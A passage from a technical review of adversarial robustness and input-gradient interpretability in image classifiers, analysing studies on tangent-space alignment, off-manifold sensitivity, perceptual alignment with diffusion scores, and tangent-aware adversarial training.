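The inference is shaky because the adversarial examples were far from the original images. The attacks had a length of up to 12. With pixel values between $-1$ and 1, as here, no MNIST image has a length above 28, and the strongest $\ell_2$ attacks used in training had length 4 on the two simpler datasets and 1.6 on CIFAR-10. Kim and colleagues equate the difference between the adversarial and the original image with the loss gradient. This is right, up to scale, for one small step, but their attacks took 40 steps, each along a new gradient. A long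 path can also end on the manifold without starting along it. For example, a straight step from a point on a circle through the centre can end on the opposite side, although it starts perpendicular to the circle. The experiment is better evidence that *following* a robust network's gradient leads to realistic images than that the gradient at the original image is tangent to the manifold.

### Tangent fractions from autoencoders

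Bordt and colleagues measured the gradient itself. They generated digits by decoding random codes with a variational autoencoder trained on MNIST, and labeled them with a separate classifier. Because every image is an output of the decoder, the decoder's derivatives with respect to the code's 10 numbers span the exact tangent space.

They trained one convolutional network on these images normally, to over 99% test accuracy, and another against $\ell_2$ attacks whose maximum length they chose at random from 1, 4 and 8 at each step. They then took the gradient of the predicted class's logit. The mean tangent fraction was 0.31 for the ordinary network and 0.68 for the robust one, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. Multiplying the ordinary network's gradient by the image, a common way to clean up gradient maps, raised its fraction only to 0.40.

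The table converts these means into the two other measures of off-manifold sensitivity. The conversion is approximate because the fraction varies from image to image.

| Gradient | Tangent fraction | Squared length off the manifold | Off/on ratio of typical responses, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.10 | 99% | 1 |
| Ordinary network | 0.31 | 90% | 0.30 |
| Robust network | 0.68 | 54% | 0.11 |

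Even the robust network has about half of its squared gradient off the manifold. Its $\rho$ under Definition 1 is around 0.54, so the off-manifold part of small random noise still moves the output slightly more than the tangent part does. The improvement over ordinary training is large by any of these measures, but it would be inaccurate to say that the gradient lies on the manifold.

The tangent space here is exact, so estimation error cannot explain the remainder. The data also fit the assumptions of Argument 1 unusually well, because every image lies exactly on the manifold. One possible explanation is that the attacks were too large for the tangent space to matter. An adversary with a budget of 8 may get most of the way from one digit to another, and the best response then depends on the straight line between the digits, which need not be tangent to the manifold.

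The table also shows how the ordinary network's gradient can align with the tangent space better than a random vector would, even though its adversarial examples leave the manifold. To first order, the most damaging perturbation of length $r$ within the tangent space changes the output by $r\|g_{\text{on}}\|$, and the most damaging one off the manifold changes it by $r\|g_{\text{off}}\|$. With a tangent fraction of 0.31, the off-manifold attack is about three times as effective as the one within the tangent space. But a random off-manifold perturbation has only 0.30 times the effect of a random tangent perturbation of equal length, because random noise spreads over more than a thousand off-manifold directions, while an adversary can concentrate on the worst one.

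The tangent fraction rose and later fell during ordinary training, but it did not show the later decline under adversarial training. In another run, Bordt and colleagues gave the images random labels, and they report that the network still picked up some properties of the manifold. This fits the observation by Melamed and colleagues that each training step adds a combination of training images to the first-layer weights, whatever the labels are. That observation would account for the early rise but not for the decline, which Bordt and colleagues describe without explaining.

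Adversarial training also raised the tangent fraction on all four datasets where Bordt and colleagues compared the two kinds of training. Results on the other datasets are harder to interpret than those on the generated digits. For photographs and medical scans, they passed the real images through an autoencoder and used the reconstructions as their dataset, so the manifold is whatever surface the autoencoder learned.

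They report that ordinary gradients beat the random baseline on all six of their datasets, but the baseline for the chest X-rays is doubtful. Each X-ray has 57,344 pixels and its code has 7,168 numbers, which gives a baseline of 0.35, not the 0.20 they report. Their figure would be correct if they had copied each greyscale image into three colour channels, as the ImageNet-trained network they fine-tuned would normally require.

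### Sensitivity as the regularization gets stronger

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with each of their four robust training methods at many strengths. They then applied the equal-length test, using tangent spaces from their 128-dimensional autoencoder, and summarized the results over 10 random seeds.

With little or no regularization, off-manifold perturbations changed the output more than on-manifold ones. As regularization increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily and dropped below on-manifold sensitivity, which stayed roughly constant and fell only under strong regularization. The pattern was the same across the training methods.

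Argument 1 predicts this order of events, and the agreement between training methods is impressive because they penalize quite different things. But a network well past the crossing could still have most of its squared gradient off the manifold, as the robust digit network does.

The flat on-manifold curve may also hide a change. Srinivas and colleagues define the network's output as a vector of probabilities, and the response of a probability depends on how confident the network is. With two classes, a small change $dz$ in the difference between the logits changes the probability $p$ by

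$$dp = p(1-p)\,dz$$

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that robust CIFAR-10 networks are typically 60% to 70% confident on images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.23 at 65% confidence and 0.05 at 95%, so a robust network's logits could be almost five times less sensitive along the manifold without changing the measured curve. The claim that robust training leaves on-manifold sensitivity unchanged may therefore hold for probabilities but not for logits, which are what Srinivas and colleagues differentiate when they display gradients. The comparison between the two curves is unaffected, because the factor applies equally to both.

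Another problem is that an autoencoder with a short code tends to produce blurry images, so its tangent directions are probably smooth patterns, while random off-manifold noise is mostly fine-grained static. Any network that ignores fine detail would then seem robust off the manifold, even if its sensitivity had nothing to do with the particular image. One could test this by replacing each image's tangent space with that of another image, or with 128 random smooth patterns. If the curves looked the same, they would reflect spatial smoothness rather than the manifold. Neither Srinivas and colleagues nor Bordt and colleagues report such a control.

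### Ordinary networks seem to differ between the studies

The two studies' results conflict for ordinary networks. In the equal-length test, a network whose gradient is closer to the tangent space than a random vector should be more robust off the manifold than on it, at least for small perturbations. Bordt and colleagues found such gradients on every dataset, including CIFAR-10, but Srinivas and colleagues found that ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are less robust off the manifold.

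The disagreement is smaller than the digit results suggest. For the CIFAR-10 images in a user study by Bordt and colleagues, the gradient of their ordinary network had a mean tangent fraction of 0.27, compared with a baseline of 0.22 for their 144-number codes. This implies that a typical off-manifold perturbation changes the output 0.79 times as much as an on-manifold perturbation of the same length. The later study's results require a ratio somewhat above 1, so a moderate difference in method could explain the disagreement.

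The size of the perturbations is one such difference. A gradient describes infinitesimal changes, but Srinivas and colleagues used perturbations of a fixed, finite length. Take a random perturbation $w$ of length $r$ in the $m$ off-manifold directions, and let $c$ be the average curvature of the output along them. The average squared response is then at least

$$\frac{r^2\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{m} + \left(\frac{c\,r^2}{2}\right)^2$$

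up to terms of third and higher order in the output's expansion. The first term shrinks as the number of directions grows, because a random perturbation is nearly orthogonal to any fixed gradient. The second doesn't shrink, provided the curvature mostly has the same sign. With the CIFAR-10 numbers above and no curvature along the manifold, the off-manifold response overtakes the on-manifold one once $c\,r$ reaches about 3% of the gradient's length. That is a small change of slope over the length of the perturbation, and ordinary networks, whose gradients can swing sharply between nearly identical images, may well exceed it.

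The choice of output could have the same effect. Bordt and colleagues differentiated one logit, while Srinivas and colleagues measured changes in the whole output vector. If the gradients of all the logits share a large tangent component, that component raises the tangent fraction of each gradient but cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities can still respond mostly to off-manifold changes.

The studies also used different images. Bordt and colleagues used only reconstructions for their CIFAR-10 network, whereas Srinivas and colleagues appear to have used the original photographs. Photographs contain fine detail that an autoencoder discards, all of which counts as off-manifold. A network can learn to use this detail, which would raise off-manifold sensitivity in the later study, as observed. However, the earlier network reached 94.1% accuracy on the reconstructions, so the reconstructions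 cannot have lost much that mattered for classification.

My own ranking would be a guess, and the networks and autoencoders also differed.

The existing results cannot separate these causes. A direct way to separate them would be to compute tangent fractions for the networks in the later study, for both the logits and the probabilities.

### Noise on a distractor

The experiments so far concern the data manifold, whereas Srinivas and colleagues tie perceptual alignment to the signal manifold. Their test of that link builds on BlockMNIST, a dataset that Shah, Jain and Netrapalli designed for *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021). Each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten digit, which determines the class, and the other always contains the same square with two diagonals.

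The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both the block with the digit and the block without information, while those of networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks highlighted only the digit. This held for a ResNet18 and for a simpler fully connected network. Shah and colleagues call the ordinary networks' behaviour feature leakage, meaning that the gradient also marks places where the digit appears in other images. They prove that leakage occurs in a very wide network with one hidden layer, on a simplified version of the dataset.

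Leakage fits the manifold account rather well. Drawing part of a digit in the empty block would produce an image with two digits, and the dataset has none. Sensitivity to that change is therefore off-manifold, and adversarial training removed it.

Shah and colleagues also tested real images, where nobody knows in advance which pixels matter. They retrained one network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only those with the smallest, then compared their accuracies. If gradients mark the informative pixels, the first network should be more accurate. Across four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the gradients of robust networks passed this test reasonably well, while those of ordinary networks sometimes failed it badly.

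Srinivas and colleagues replaced the square with a letter "A" and added noise to either the digit or the letter. An ordinary ResNet18 was already more robust to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained one. They take this as evidence that robust networks are off-manifold robust with respect to the signal manifold, because the letter is a distractor and noise on it is off that manifold by definition.

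But noise on the digit is mostly off the manifold too. If the digits vary in about 10 directions, as in the generated dataset, and the noise covers a block of 28 by 28 pixels, only about 1.3% of its squared length lies in the tangent space. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that robust networks respond less to regions without information about the label. The letter is also an easy distractor, because only its position changes. A background that varied from image to image, or that helped to interpret the digit, would be a harder test.

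### How far from the data the insensitivity reaches

A network that ignored off-manifold changes of *any* size would classify some very strange images as cats. For example, if all images lay on the horizontal axis of the plane and the output depended only on $x_1$, the points classified as cats would form a vertical strip. The strip would be two-dimensional, although the images of cats would lie on a line. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding set would extend in all 2,944 off-manifold directions.

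Salvatore and colleagues measured the size of such sets in 2026 and found what looks like the opposite. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample from it, they start with uniformly random pixels and follow the gradient of the class's log probability until the probability passes the threshold. They estimate the dimension of the samples mainly by the participation ratio,

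$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the samples' principal components. It equals $m$ if the samples vary equally in $m$ directions and not at all in the others.

The participation ratio, an estimate of dimension, was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for photographs of a single class. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust. A second estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, also fell. More robust networks seem to accept a lower-dimensional set of inputs, but that set would be high-dimensional if they were completely insensitive to off-manifold changes.

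Strictly speaking, the dimension of the set never falls. The output is continuous, so a small enough change in any direction keeps the probability above 0.9, and the set has the full 3,072 dimensions for every network. What the participation ratio measures is how evenly the samples spread their variance, and a few directions of large variance can dominate it. The starting noise has a variance of $1/12$ in each direction, or 256 in total. Suppose that gradient ascent adds a variance of 6 in each of ten directions and leaves the noise in the other 3,062 untouched. The participation ratio drops from 3,072 to

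$$\frac{(256 + 60)^2}{10 \times 6.08^2 + 3062/144} \approx 255$$

This is roughly the value for the most robust networks, yet 81% of the variance in the example is still the original static. A network can therefore have a low participation ratio even if it ignores almost every direction.

The full list of variances is more informative. For ordinary networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that the variances formed a narrow peak around 0.1, close to the starting noise's variance of 0.083. Gradient ascent had evidently changed these images very little before the network became confident. For robust networks, the peak was much broader, and the variance had shrunk in some directions. Apart from keeping pixel values within their allowed range, gradient ascent changes an image mainly in directions that affect the network's output. The shrinkage therefore suggests that robust networks respond to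 some of the noise, so they are unlikely to be completely insensitive to off-manifold changes this far from the data.

That need not conflict with off-manifold robustness near photographs. The robust CIFAR-10 networks in the study come from a leaderboard that tests them against changes of up to $8/255$ per pixel value, which have a Euclidean length of at most 1.7. A uniformly random image is typically at least 16 away from any given photograph. A network can ignore static of length up to 1.7 and still treat an image of pure static as belonging to no class.

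The 90% threshold complicates the comparison between networks. Robust networks usually give correctly classified photographs a probability of 60% to 70%, so the threshold excludes most real photographs of the class. A less confident network would have a smaller accepted set even if it were equally sensitive in every direction, so some of the apparent effect of robustness could be due to lower confidence.

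Salvatore and colleagues also found that in one of the most robust networks, samples from the classes with the lowest participation ratios (between 80 and 140) were recognizable as horses, dogs and deer, while most other samples looked like noise. But the main directions of variation in a network's samples overlapped with those of real photographs barely more than chance would predict, even for the most robust networks. If gradients far from the data pointed along the directions in which photographs vary, the overlap should be much larger. The tangent alignment that Bordt and colleagues measured at images in the dataset is therefore probably a good deal weaker farther from those images.

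### Larger images and transformers

Salvatore and colleagues repeated their analysis on ImageNet, using robust networks taken partly from papers on vision transformers. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of one class. The ratio again fell as robust accuracy rose. This extends the result about accepted inputs to newer and larger models but doesn't measure whether their gradients are tangent to the image manifold at real images.

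*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) studies attacks that reconstruct a classifier's training images. It reports that these attacks work better when the classifier's loss gradients are more aligned with the tangent space of an image generator. To test this, it adds a term to the training loss that rewards alignment between input gradients and tangent spaces derived from the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Because this trains the classifier directly for alignment, the experiment does not show whether robust training also produces alignment.

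Nobody seems to have repeated the tangent-fraction or equal-length measurements on robust transformers or large datasets in 2025 or 2026, though a less prominent replication may exist. The direct evidence still comes from convolutional networks trained in 2023 or earlier, mostly on 32×32-pixel images.

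## Weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness

In the CIFAR-10 networks, the late fall in on-manifold sensitivity coincides with a steep fall in accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues use this to distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Above on-manifold sensitivity | About the same as without regularization | High |
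| Bayes-aligned robustness | Below on-manifold sensitivity | About the same as without regularization | High |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Low | Low |

The boundaries between the three regimes are not all sharp. Weak robustness ends where the two sensitivity curves cross, and at that point the gradient is only about as tangent to the manifold as a random vector. Excessive robustness has no numerical threshold. A threshold on sensitivity alone would not work, because dividing all of a network's logits by 100 makes its probabilities almost insensitive in every direction without changing any predicted class. The definition therefore has to include low accuracy.

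The name "Bayes-aligned" is partly a hypothesis, because Srinivas and colleagues have only a diffusion model's score to stand in for the Bayes-optimal gradient.

### Alignment with the score rises, peaks and falls

For each test image, they compute the network's input gradient and the score, and compare the two as pictures using LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). LPIPS passes both pictures through AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and measures how much the internal activations differ between them. They plot 1 − LPIPS, so a higher value means the pictures are more alike.

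For the CIFAR-10 networks, the similarity rose gradually with the strength of regularization, peaked at an intermediate strength and then fell. Gradient-norm regularization, randomized smoothing and adversarial training all produced this pattern. The gradients also showed recognizable structure near the peak and little at either end.

The ImageNet-64x64 experiments used only adversarial training. Similarity again rose and then fell as robustness increased, and the networks trained against the largest perturbations also lost accuracy. For full-size ImageNet, the paper used robust ResNet18 networks that other researchers had released in 2020. Similarity rose with robustness there too, but the collection contains no excessively robust networks, so the paper did not test whether similarity falls at that scale. The score used for comparison is also coarser, because the paper estimated it after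 shrinking each photograph to 64 by 64 pixels.

Part of the fall in similarity on CIFAR-10 could come from the training procedure. For large penalties on the gradient norm or on the response to noise, Srinivas and colleagues lowered the learning rate in proportion to the penalty but appear to have kept the same 200 epochs. The classification loss then has less total effect on the weights, so the most heavily penalized networks may be undertrained. This can't be the whole explanation, because similarity also falls with adversarial training and randomized smoothing, for which they describe no such adjustment.

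### Why tangency explains the rise but not the fall

Similarity might fall once the gradient is nearly tangent to the data manifold, rather than level off as it should if off-manifold robustness were all that mattered for perceptual alignment. A small regression example with invented numbers illustrates why.

Ridge regression fits a linear model by minimizing the squared error plus $\lambda\|w\|^2$. If the input directions are uncorrelated, each weight has its own objective, $s^2w^2 - 2cw + \lambda w^2$ plus a constant, where $s^2$ is the variance of the data along the direction and $c$ is its covariance with the target. The minimum is at

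$$w = \frac{c}{s^2 + \lambda}$$

Suppose a tangent direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.9 with the target, which also has variance 1. A normal direction has variance 0.001 and, in the training sample, covariance 0.01 with the target. Suppose the true value of this second covariance is zero and the sample value is a coincidence, of a size typical for about ten training images. To compute an accuracy, assume that all variables are normally distributed and that the model predicts only the sign of the target.

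| $\lambda$ | Tangent weight | Normal weight | Tangent fraction | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.09 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 86% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 86% |

Light regularization removes nearly all of the weight normal to the manifold, which corresponds to the rise in alignment. Stronger regularization shrinks the weights further but doesn't reduce alignment or accuracy. At $\lambda = 10$ the gradient is even closer to tangent, and accuracy is unchanged because shrinking $w$ doesn't change the sign of the prediction.

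The fall appears when there is more than one tangent direction. Add a second one, perhaps the overall brightness of the picture, with variance 100 and covariance 2:

| $\lambda$ | Weight on the original tangent direction | Weight on brightness | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.020 | 87% |
| 10 | 0.082 | 0.018 | 69% |
| 100 | 0.0089 | 0.0100 | 59% |

The tangent fraction is at least 0.99 in every row, yet at $\lambda = 100$ the model relies mostly on brightness, which predicts the target poorly. When $\lambda$ is far larger than all the variances, each weight is close to $c/\lambda$, so the variance no longer offsets the covariance. Directions along which images vary a lot then get too much weight relative to the others.

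In photographs, the directions of highest variance are mostly smooth patterns of light and dark. A heavily regularized network might therefore have a gradient that is tangent to the manifold but too blurry to resemble an object. This is only a possible cause, because Srinivas and colleagues don't report how smooth the gradients of their excessively robust networks are, and deep networks can fail in other ways.

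By the same reasoning, similarity could peak simply because the network's smoothing matches that of the reference score. For the two Gaussian classes discussed earlier, the best log-odds gradient under training noise $\sigma_t$ is $(\Sigma + \sigma_t^2 I)^{-1}\Delta$. The score of a class with mean $\mu$, at noise level $\sigma$, is $(\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}(\mu - x)$. The two matrices are equal when $\sigma_t = \sigma$, so the gradient and the score then suppress fine detail to the same degree.

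Srinivas and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10 and $\sigma = 1.2$ on ImageNet-64x64, values they chose before running the LPIPS comparison to make the score look as good as possible. They therefore did not tune the noise level to produce a peak, but their choice still determines how much detail the reference picture contains. One could repeat the comparison at several noise levels. If the peak moved towards stronger regularization as $\sigma$ increased, its position would be weak evidence of where a network is closest to Bayes-optimal.

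### Summed gradients on CIFAR-10

The main CIFAR-10 comparison has a more basic problem. It uses an unconditional diffusion model, whose score describes images of all classes together. To get a matching quantity from the classifier, Srinivas and colleagues sum the gradients of all ten logits.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, had already pointed out that logit gradients are not unique. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit changes each logit gradient by $\nabla g(x)$, which can be anything, but leaves the softmax probabilities and the loss unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, an ImageNet network. Such an alteration badly distorted heat maps computed from the logits but did not change those computed from the probabilities.

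Summing over the classes makes this worse. Let $\bar z$ be the average of the $C$ logits. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{C} \nabla_x z_i = C\,\nabla_x \bar z$$

and the probabilities depend only on the differences $z_i - \bar z$. The summed gradient is therefore exactly the part that has no influence on the prediction. Replacing each $z_i$ with $z_i - \bar z$ would give a network with identical probabilities whose summed gradient is zero for every image.

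The logits of a ResNet18 are linear in its last hidden layer $h$, with $z_i = w_i^\top h(x) + b_i$. Adding the same vector to every $w_i$ does not change the probabilities. Any loss that depends only on the probabilities, such as those of adversarial training and randomized smoothing, therefore has zero derivative along this change, so plain gradient descent leaves $\sum_i w_i$ at its random initial value. Weight decay can shrink this vector but doesn't change its direction. The summed logit is then, up to a constant, a random linear combination of the hidden features. If its gradient resembles the score, robust training has probably made the hidden features respond to image-like patterns. That result is interesting, but it concerns the features rather than the classifier's decision.

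The sum is not quite the right counterpart of the unconditional score either. Srinivas and Fleuret read the logits as log densities up to a constant, so that $p(x \mid y=i) \propto e^{z_i}$ for equally common classes. The density of all images together is then proportional to $\sum_i e^{z_i}$, and its score is

$$\nabla_x \log \sum_i e^{z_i} = \sum_i p(y=i \mid x)\,\nabla_x z_i$$

This weights each class by its probability, whereas Srinivas and colleagues weight all classes equally.

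Their supplement contains a good reply to the objection about summing. They compare the gradient of the predicted class's logit alone with a class-conditional diffusion model, and find no qualitative difference from the summed version on CIFAR-10. Both ImageNet comparisons already use the single logit. The rise and fall therefore doesn't depend on the sum.

A single logit may still depend on the arbitrary function $g$, because it equals $\bar z + (z_i - \bar z)$ and so includes $\bar z$, which the softmax ignores. Srinivas and Fleuret's interpretation gives a reason to keep $\bar z$, since it would belong to the network's implicit model of what images look like. The classification loss does not encourage this model to be accurate, but Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that ordinary training improves it as a side effect.

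A more direct test is possible with the same two diffusion models. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of the log probability of a class is the conditional score minus the unconditional score. If $D(x, \sigma \mid y)$ is the conditional model's denoised image and $D(x, \sigma)$ the unconditional model's, then for noisy images

$$\nabla_x \log p_\sigma(y \mid x) = \frac{D(x, \sigma \mid y) - D(x, \sigma)}{\sigma^2}$$

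This is the gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier, up to the errors of the two models. Those errors may obscure the difference at low noise but should matter less at $\sigma = 0.5$. One could compare this difference with the gradient of the network's log probability, which $g$ doesn't affect. Srinivas and colleagues use both diffusion models but report no comparison with the difference between them.

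### Accuracy while alignment is rising

Srinivas and colleagues describe the networks near the peak as accurate. In 2019, however, Kim and colleagues found that networks with more interpretable loss gradients tended to have lower test accuracy, in a nearly monotonic relation. They had trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 against attacks of increasing strength, using 21 budgets from 0 to 1.6 for $\ell_2$ attacks.

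Kim and colleagues used "interpretable" in a different sense. They ranked the pixels of every CIFAR-10 image by the gradient, replaced a fraction of them with a constant value, and trained new networks on the altered images. ROAR (Remove and Retrain) replaces the highest-ranked pixels, so a good ranking should make the new networks less accurate. KAR (Keep and Retrain) replaces the lowest-ranked pixels, so a good ranking should preserve accuracy. They tested fractions from 10% to 90%, averaged three new networks each time, and subtracted the result for a random ranking. The trade-off appeared in both tests, except for the plain gradients of $\ell_2$-trained networks under KAR.

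ROAR and KAR are also imperfect for this purpose. If a gradient traces the outline of a dog, removing the highest-ranked pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole from which a new network could still infer the class. KAR has the opposite bias, because the pixels it keeps form the outline. The trade-off is more credible because it appears in both tests.

The trade-off conflicts less with the three regimes than it first appears to. Kim and colleagues used pixel values between −1 and 1, so an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.6 in their experiments corresponds to 0.8 on the more common scale from 0 to 1. All their networks may therefore have been on the rising part of the curve. Their ordinary network was also only 73.6% accurate, so a network with more capacity might lose less accuracy. The results do contradict the idea that alignment improves without any loss of accuracy until excessive robustness begins.

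The early part of the rise does seem to come with little loss of accuracy. Adversarial training with small perturbations already produces perceptually aligned gradients, in networks that are not very robust to attacks and only slightly less accurate on clean images. In the ridge example, too, most of the improvement in tangency comes from very light regularization.

Training directly for alignment with the data density also reduced accuracy. When Srinivas and Fleuret trained a CIFAR-100 network with a penalty that pushes its logit gradients towards the score, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%, although they found settings that reduced it less. The penalty made the network's gradients more structured, while training against alignment made them less structured.

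The Bayes-optimal classifier is by definition the most accurate one possible, so if these networks are approaching it, their loss of some accuracy needs an explanation. The likely one is that each noise level has a different Bayes-optimal classifier. As in the example of the Gaussian classes, the best classifier for noisy images is less accurate on clean images than the best classifier for those. A network can therefore get closer to the optimum for $\sigma = 0.5$ while moving away from the optimum for clean photographs.

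### Whether off-manifold perturbations cost accuracy

According to Argument 1, reducing off-manifold sensitivity doesn't lower accuracy unless the network also becomes insensitive along the manifold. Yi, Lai and Li (2026) argue almost the opposite in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*. In their account, training on adversarial examples with a large component normal to the manifold distorts the decision boundary and so lowers accuracy on clean images.

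Their method, TART, trains an autoencoder with 128-dimensional codes and estimates a tangent space at each training image. In each batch, it computes an adversarial perturbation for every image as usual and measures the length of the perturbation's projection onto the tangent space. It then trains on the adversarial versions of the half of the images with the longest projections and the clean versions of the rest.

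On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network reached 90.7% accuracy on clean images with ordinary training, 81.5% with standard adversarial training and 83.5% with TART. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, was 35.9% with standard adversarial training and 36.6% with TART. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, TART raised clean accuracy from 49.9% to 53.2%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed about the same.

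These gains don't establish that the normal parts were the problem, because TART also halves the number of adversarial examples. Training on more clean images should improve clean accuracy whichever images are chosen. When Yi and colleagues kept the adversarial version for 75% of the batch, clean accuracy was 82.1%, between the results for 100% and 50%. They report no CIFAR-10 run that chooses the half at random, which would be the obvious control. Robustness did not suffer, which is mildly in TART's favour, though a random half might have preserved it too.

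They also ran a reversed version of TART on artificial data, where they know the tangent spaces exactly. They sampled points from a hemisphere divided into class regions and embedded in a space of 100 to 400 dimensions. TART used adversarial versions of the quarter of points whose perturbations had the longest tangent components, and the reversed method used the quarter with the shortest. With four classes, 100 dimensions and a perturbation bound of 0.03, TART reached 95.3% clean accuracy and 63.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 91.9% and 57.5% for the reversed method. TART scored higher on both measures in every setting. Both methods used the same number of adversarial examples, so the choice of examples matters on the hemisphere.

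It is less clear that the explanation carries over to photographs. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Yi and colleagues found that the angle between adversarial perturbations and the tangent space averaged 74° and ranged from 57° to 81°. An angle of 74° means a tangent fraction of 0.28, close to the 0.27 that Bordt and colleagues found for gradients. The normal part is then 96% as long as the whole perturbation, and even at 57° it is 84% as long. Unless adversarial training changes these angles a great deal, the perturbations in both halves of a batch are mostly normal, so selecting one half hardly avoids large normal parts.

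Their theoretical argument doesn't help here. It bounds the difference between a classifier's error on clean and adversarial data by four times the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is 1 whenever the distributions don't overlap. If clean images lie exactly on a manifold and adversarial examples lie off it, the bound is therefore 4, however small the components of the perturbations normal to the manifold are. That is uninformative, because two error rates can't differ by more than 1.

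The two accounts may concern different normal directions. In a three-dimensional example that Yi and colleagues take from earlier work, the classes lie on two noisy circles parallel to a plane, and the third coordinate separates them. Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 100% to 92%, while TART reached 96% with slightly better robustness. The third coordinate is normal to the circles but informative, like the beak in Haldar and colleagues' example, so a classifier that becomes insensitive to it loses accuracy. Nobody has measured how many of the normal directions of photographs are informative.

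### The robustness of the Bayes-optimal classifier as a limit

Srinivas and colleagues suggest that robust training should not make a classifier more robust than the Bayes-optimal one. They also criticize robustness benchmarks for not distinguishing on-manifold from off-manifold robustness. The suggestion about training is sensible, since a classifier that responds less than the optimal one to informative changes must be discarding evidence. But applying it requires knowing how sensitive the optimal classifier is.

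The limit depends on the noise level even in a fully known problem. Suppose two classes vary along one tangent direction with variance 1, and their means are 2 apart. With added noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the log-odds gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier is $2/(1+\sigma^2)$, which is 2 for clean data, 1.6 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 1 at $\sigma = 1$. A network with a gradient of 1.6 therefore matches the Bayes-optimal classifier at $\sigma = 0.5$ but is too robust for clean data.

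Human vision gives a rough idea of the limit for photographs. Changing each pixel value by at most $8/255$ almost never alters what a person sees, so if people's judgments define the classes, an ideal classifier should be right about nearly all images changed by that amount. Yet the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in Yi and colleagues' study was correct on 82% of clean images and only 36% under attack. The 36% is an upper bound on its accuracy under attack, because a stronger attack might fool the network more often.

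Salvatore and colleagues also found a large gap between machine and human perception in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They sampled inputs that matched a description about twice as strongly as a typical photograph does. For 32-by-32 inputs matching "a photo of a cat", the participation ratio was 2,650, compared with 10 for real photographs of cats. At CLIP's full input size, the dimensions of inputs matching meaningful descriptions were statistically indistinguishable from those of inputs matching a string of random letters.

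So when present-day networks lose accuracy under stronger regularization, it is probably because training makes them insensitive in the wrong directions, not because they have reached the overall robustness of an ideal classifier. In the ridge example with one tangent direction, $\lambda = 10$ gives a tangent weight of 0.08, where 0.9 is optimal, and a normal weight of 0.001, where zero is optimal. That model is about eleven times too robust along the manifold and still not robust enough off it. A single number for robustness, such as accuracy under attacks of a fixed size, can't distinguish these two errors.

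The limit would therefore have to apply to each direction separately. The difference between a conditional and an unconditional diffusion score could provide an estimate at a chosen noise level, but it would include the errors of both models and leave open which noise level to choose. In practice, the available warning sign is a drop in accuracy on held-out images, and in Kim and colleagues' results that drop can begin well before alignment peaks.

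## Whether lying in the tangent space makes a gradient meaningful to people

Srinivas and colleagues hypothesize (Hypothesis 1) that a classifier's input gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold, and so highlight only the parts of an image that carry information about the label. A year earlier, Bordt and colleagues made the weaker claim that lying in the tangent space of the *data* manifold is necessary but not sufficient for a gradient map to explain a prediction. They also expected maps to look more structured and explanatory the closer they lie to that tangent space.

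Taken literally, Hypothesis 1 implies that even the robust digit network's gradients are not perceptually aligned, because about half of its squared gradient lies off the manifold. The hypothesis therefore only makes sense as a claim about degrees. Part of it is also true by definition. Srinivas and colleagues use "perceptual alignment" partly to mean that robust gradients highlight informative regions and ignore distractors, and a gradient on the signal manifold ignores distractor pixels because it is zero there. The hypothesis also claims that such gradients, and no others, look to people like features of the class, and this part could be false.

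The direct evidence for the hypothesis is weak. It comes from the digit images with an added letter "A", where the adversarially trained network's gradients look perceptually aligned. But that network differs from the ordinary one in many ways, so the comparison can't show that its gradients look aligned because they lie on the signal manifold.

### Three meanings of "meaningful"

Someone who calls a gradient map meaningful may mean that it looks structured, that it shows what the classifier uses, or that it shows what matters for the label. These properties can come apart, as some pictures one could display for a handwritten 3 illustrate:

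| Picture | Looks structured | Shows what the classifier uses | Shows what matters for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tangent vector | Yes | No | No |
| Gradient of a classifier that reacts to static | No | Yes | No |
| Map of how much nearby images vary at each pixel | Probably | No | Largely |

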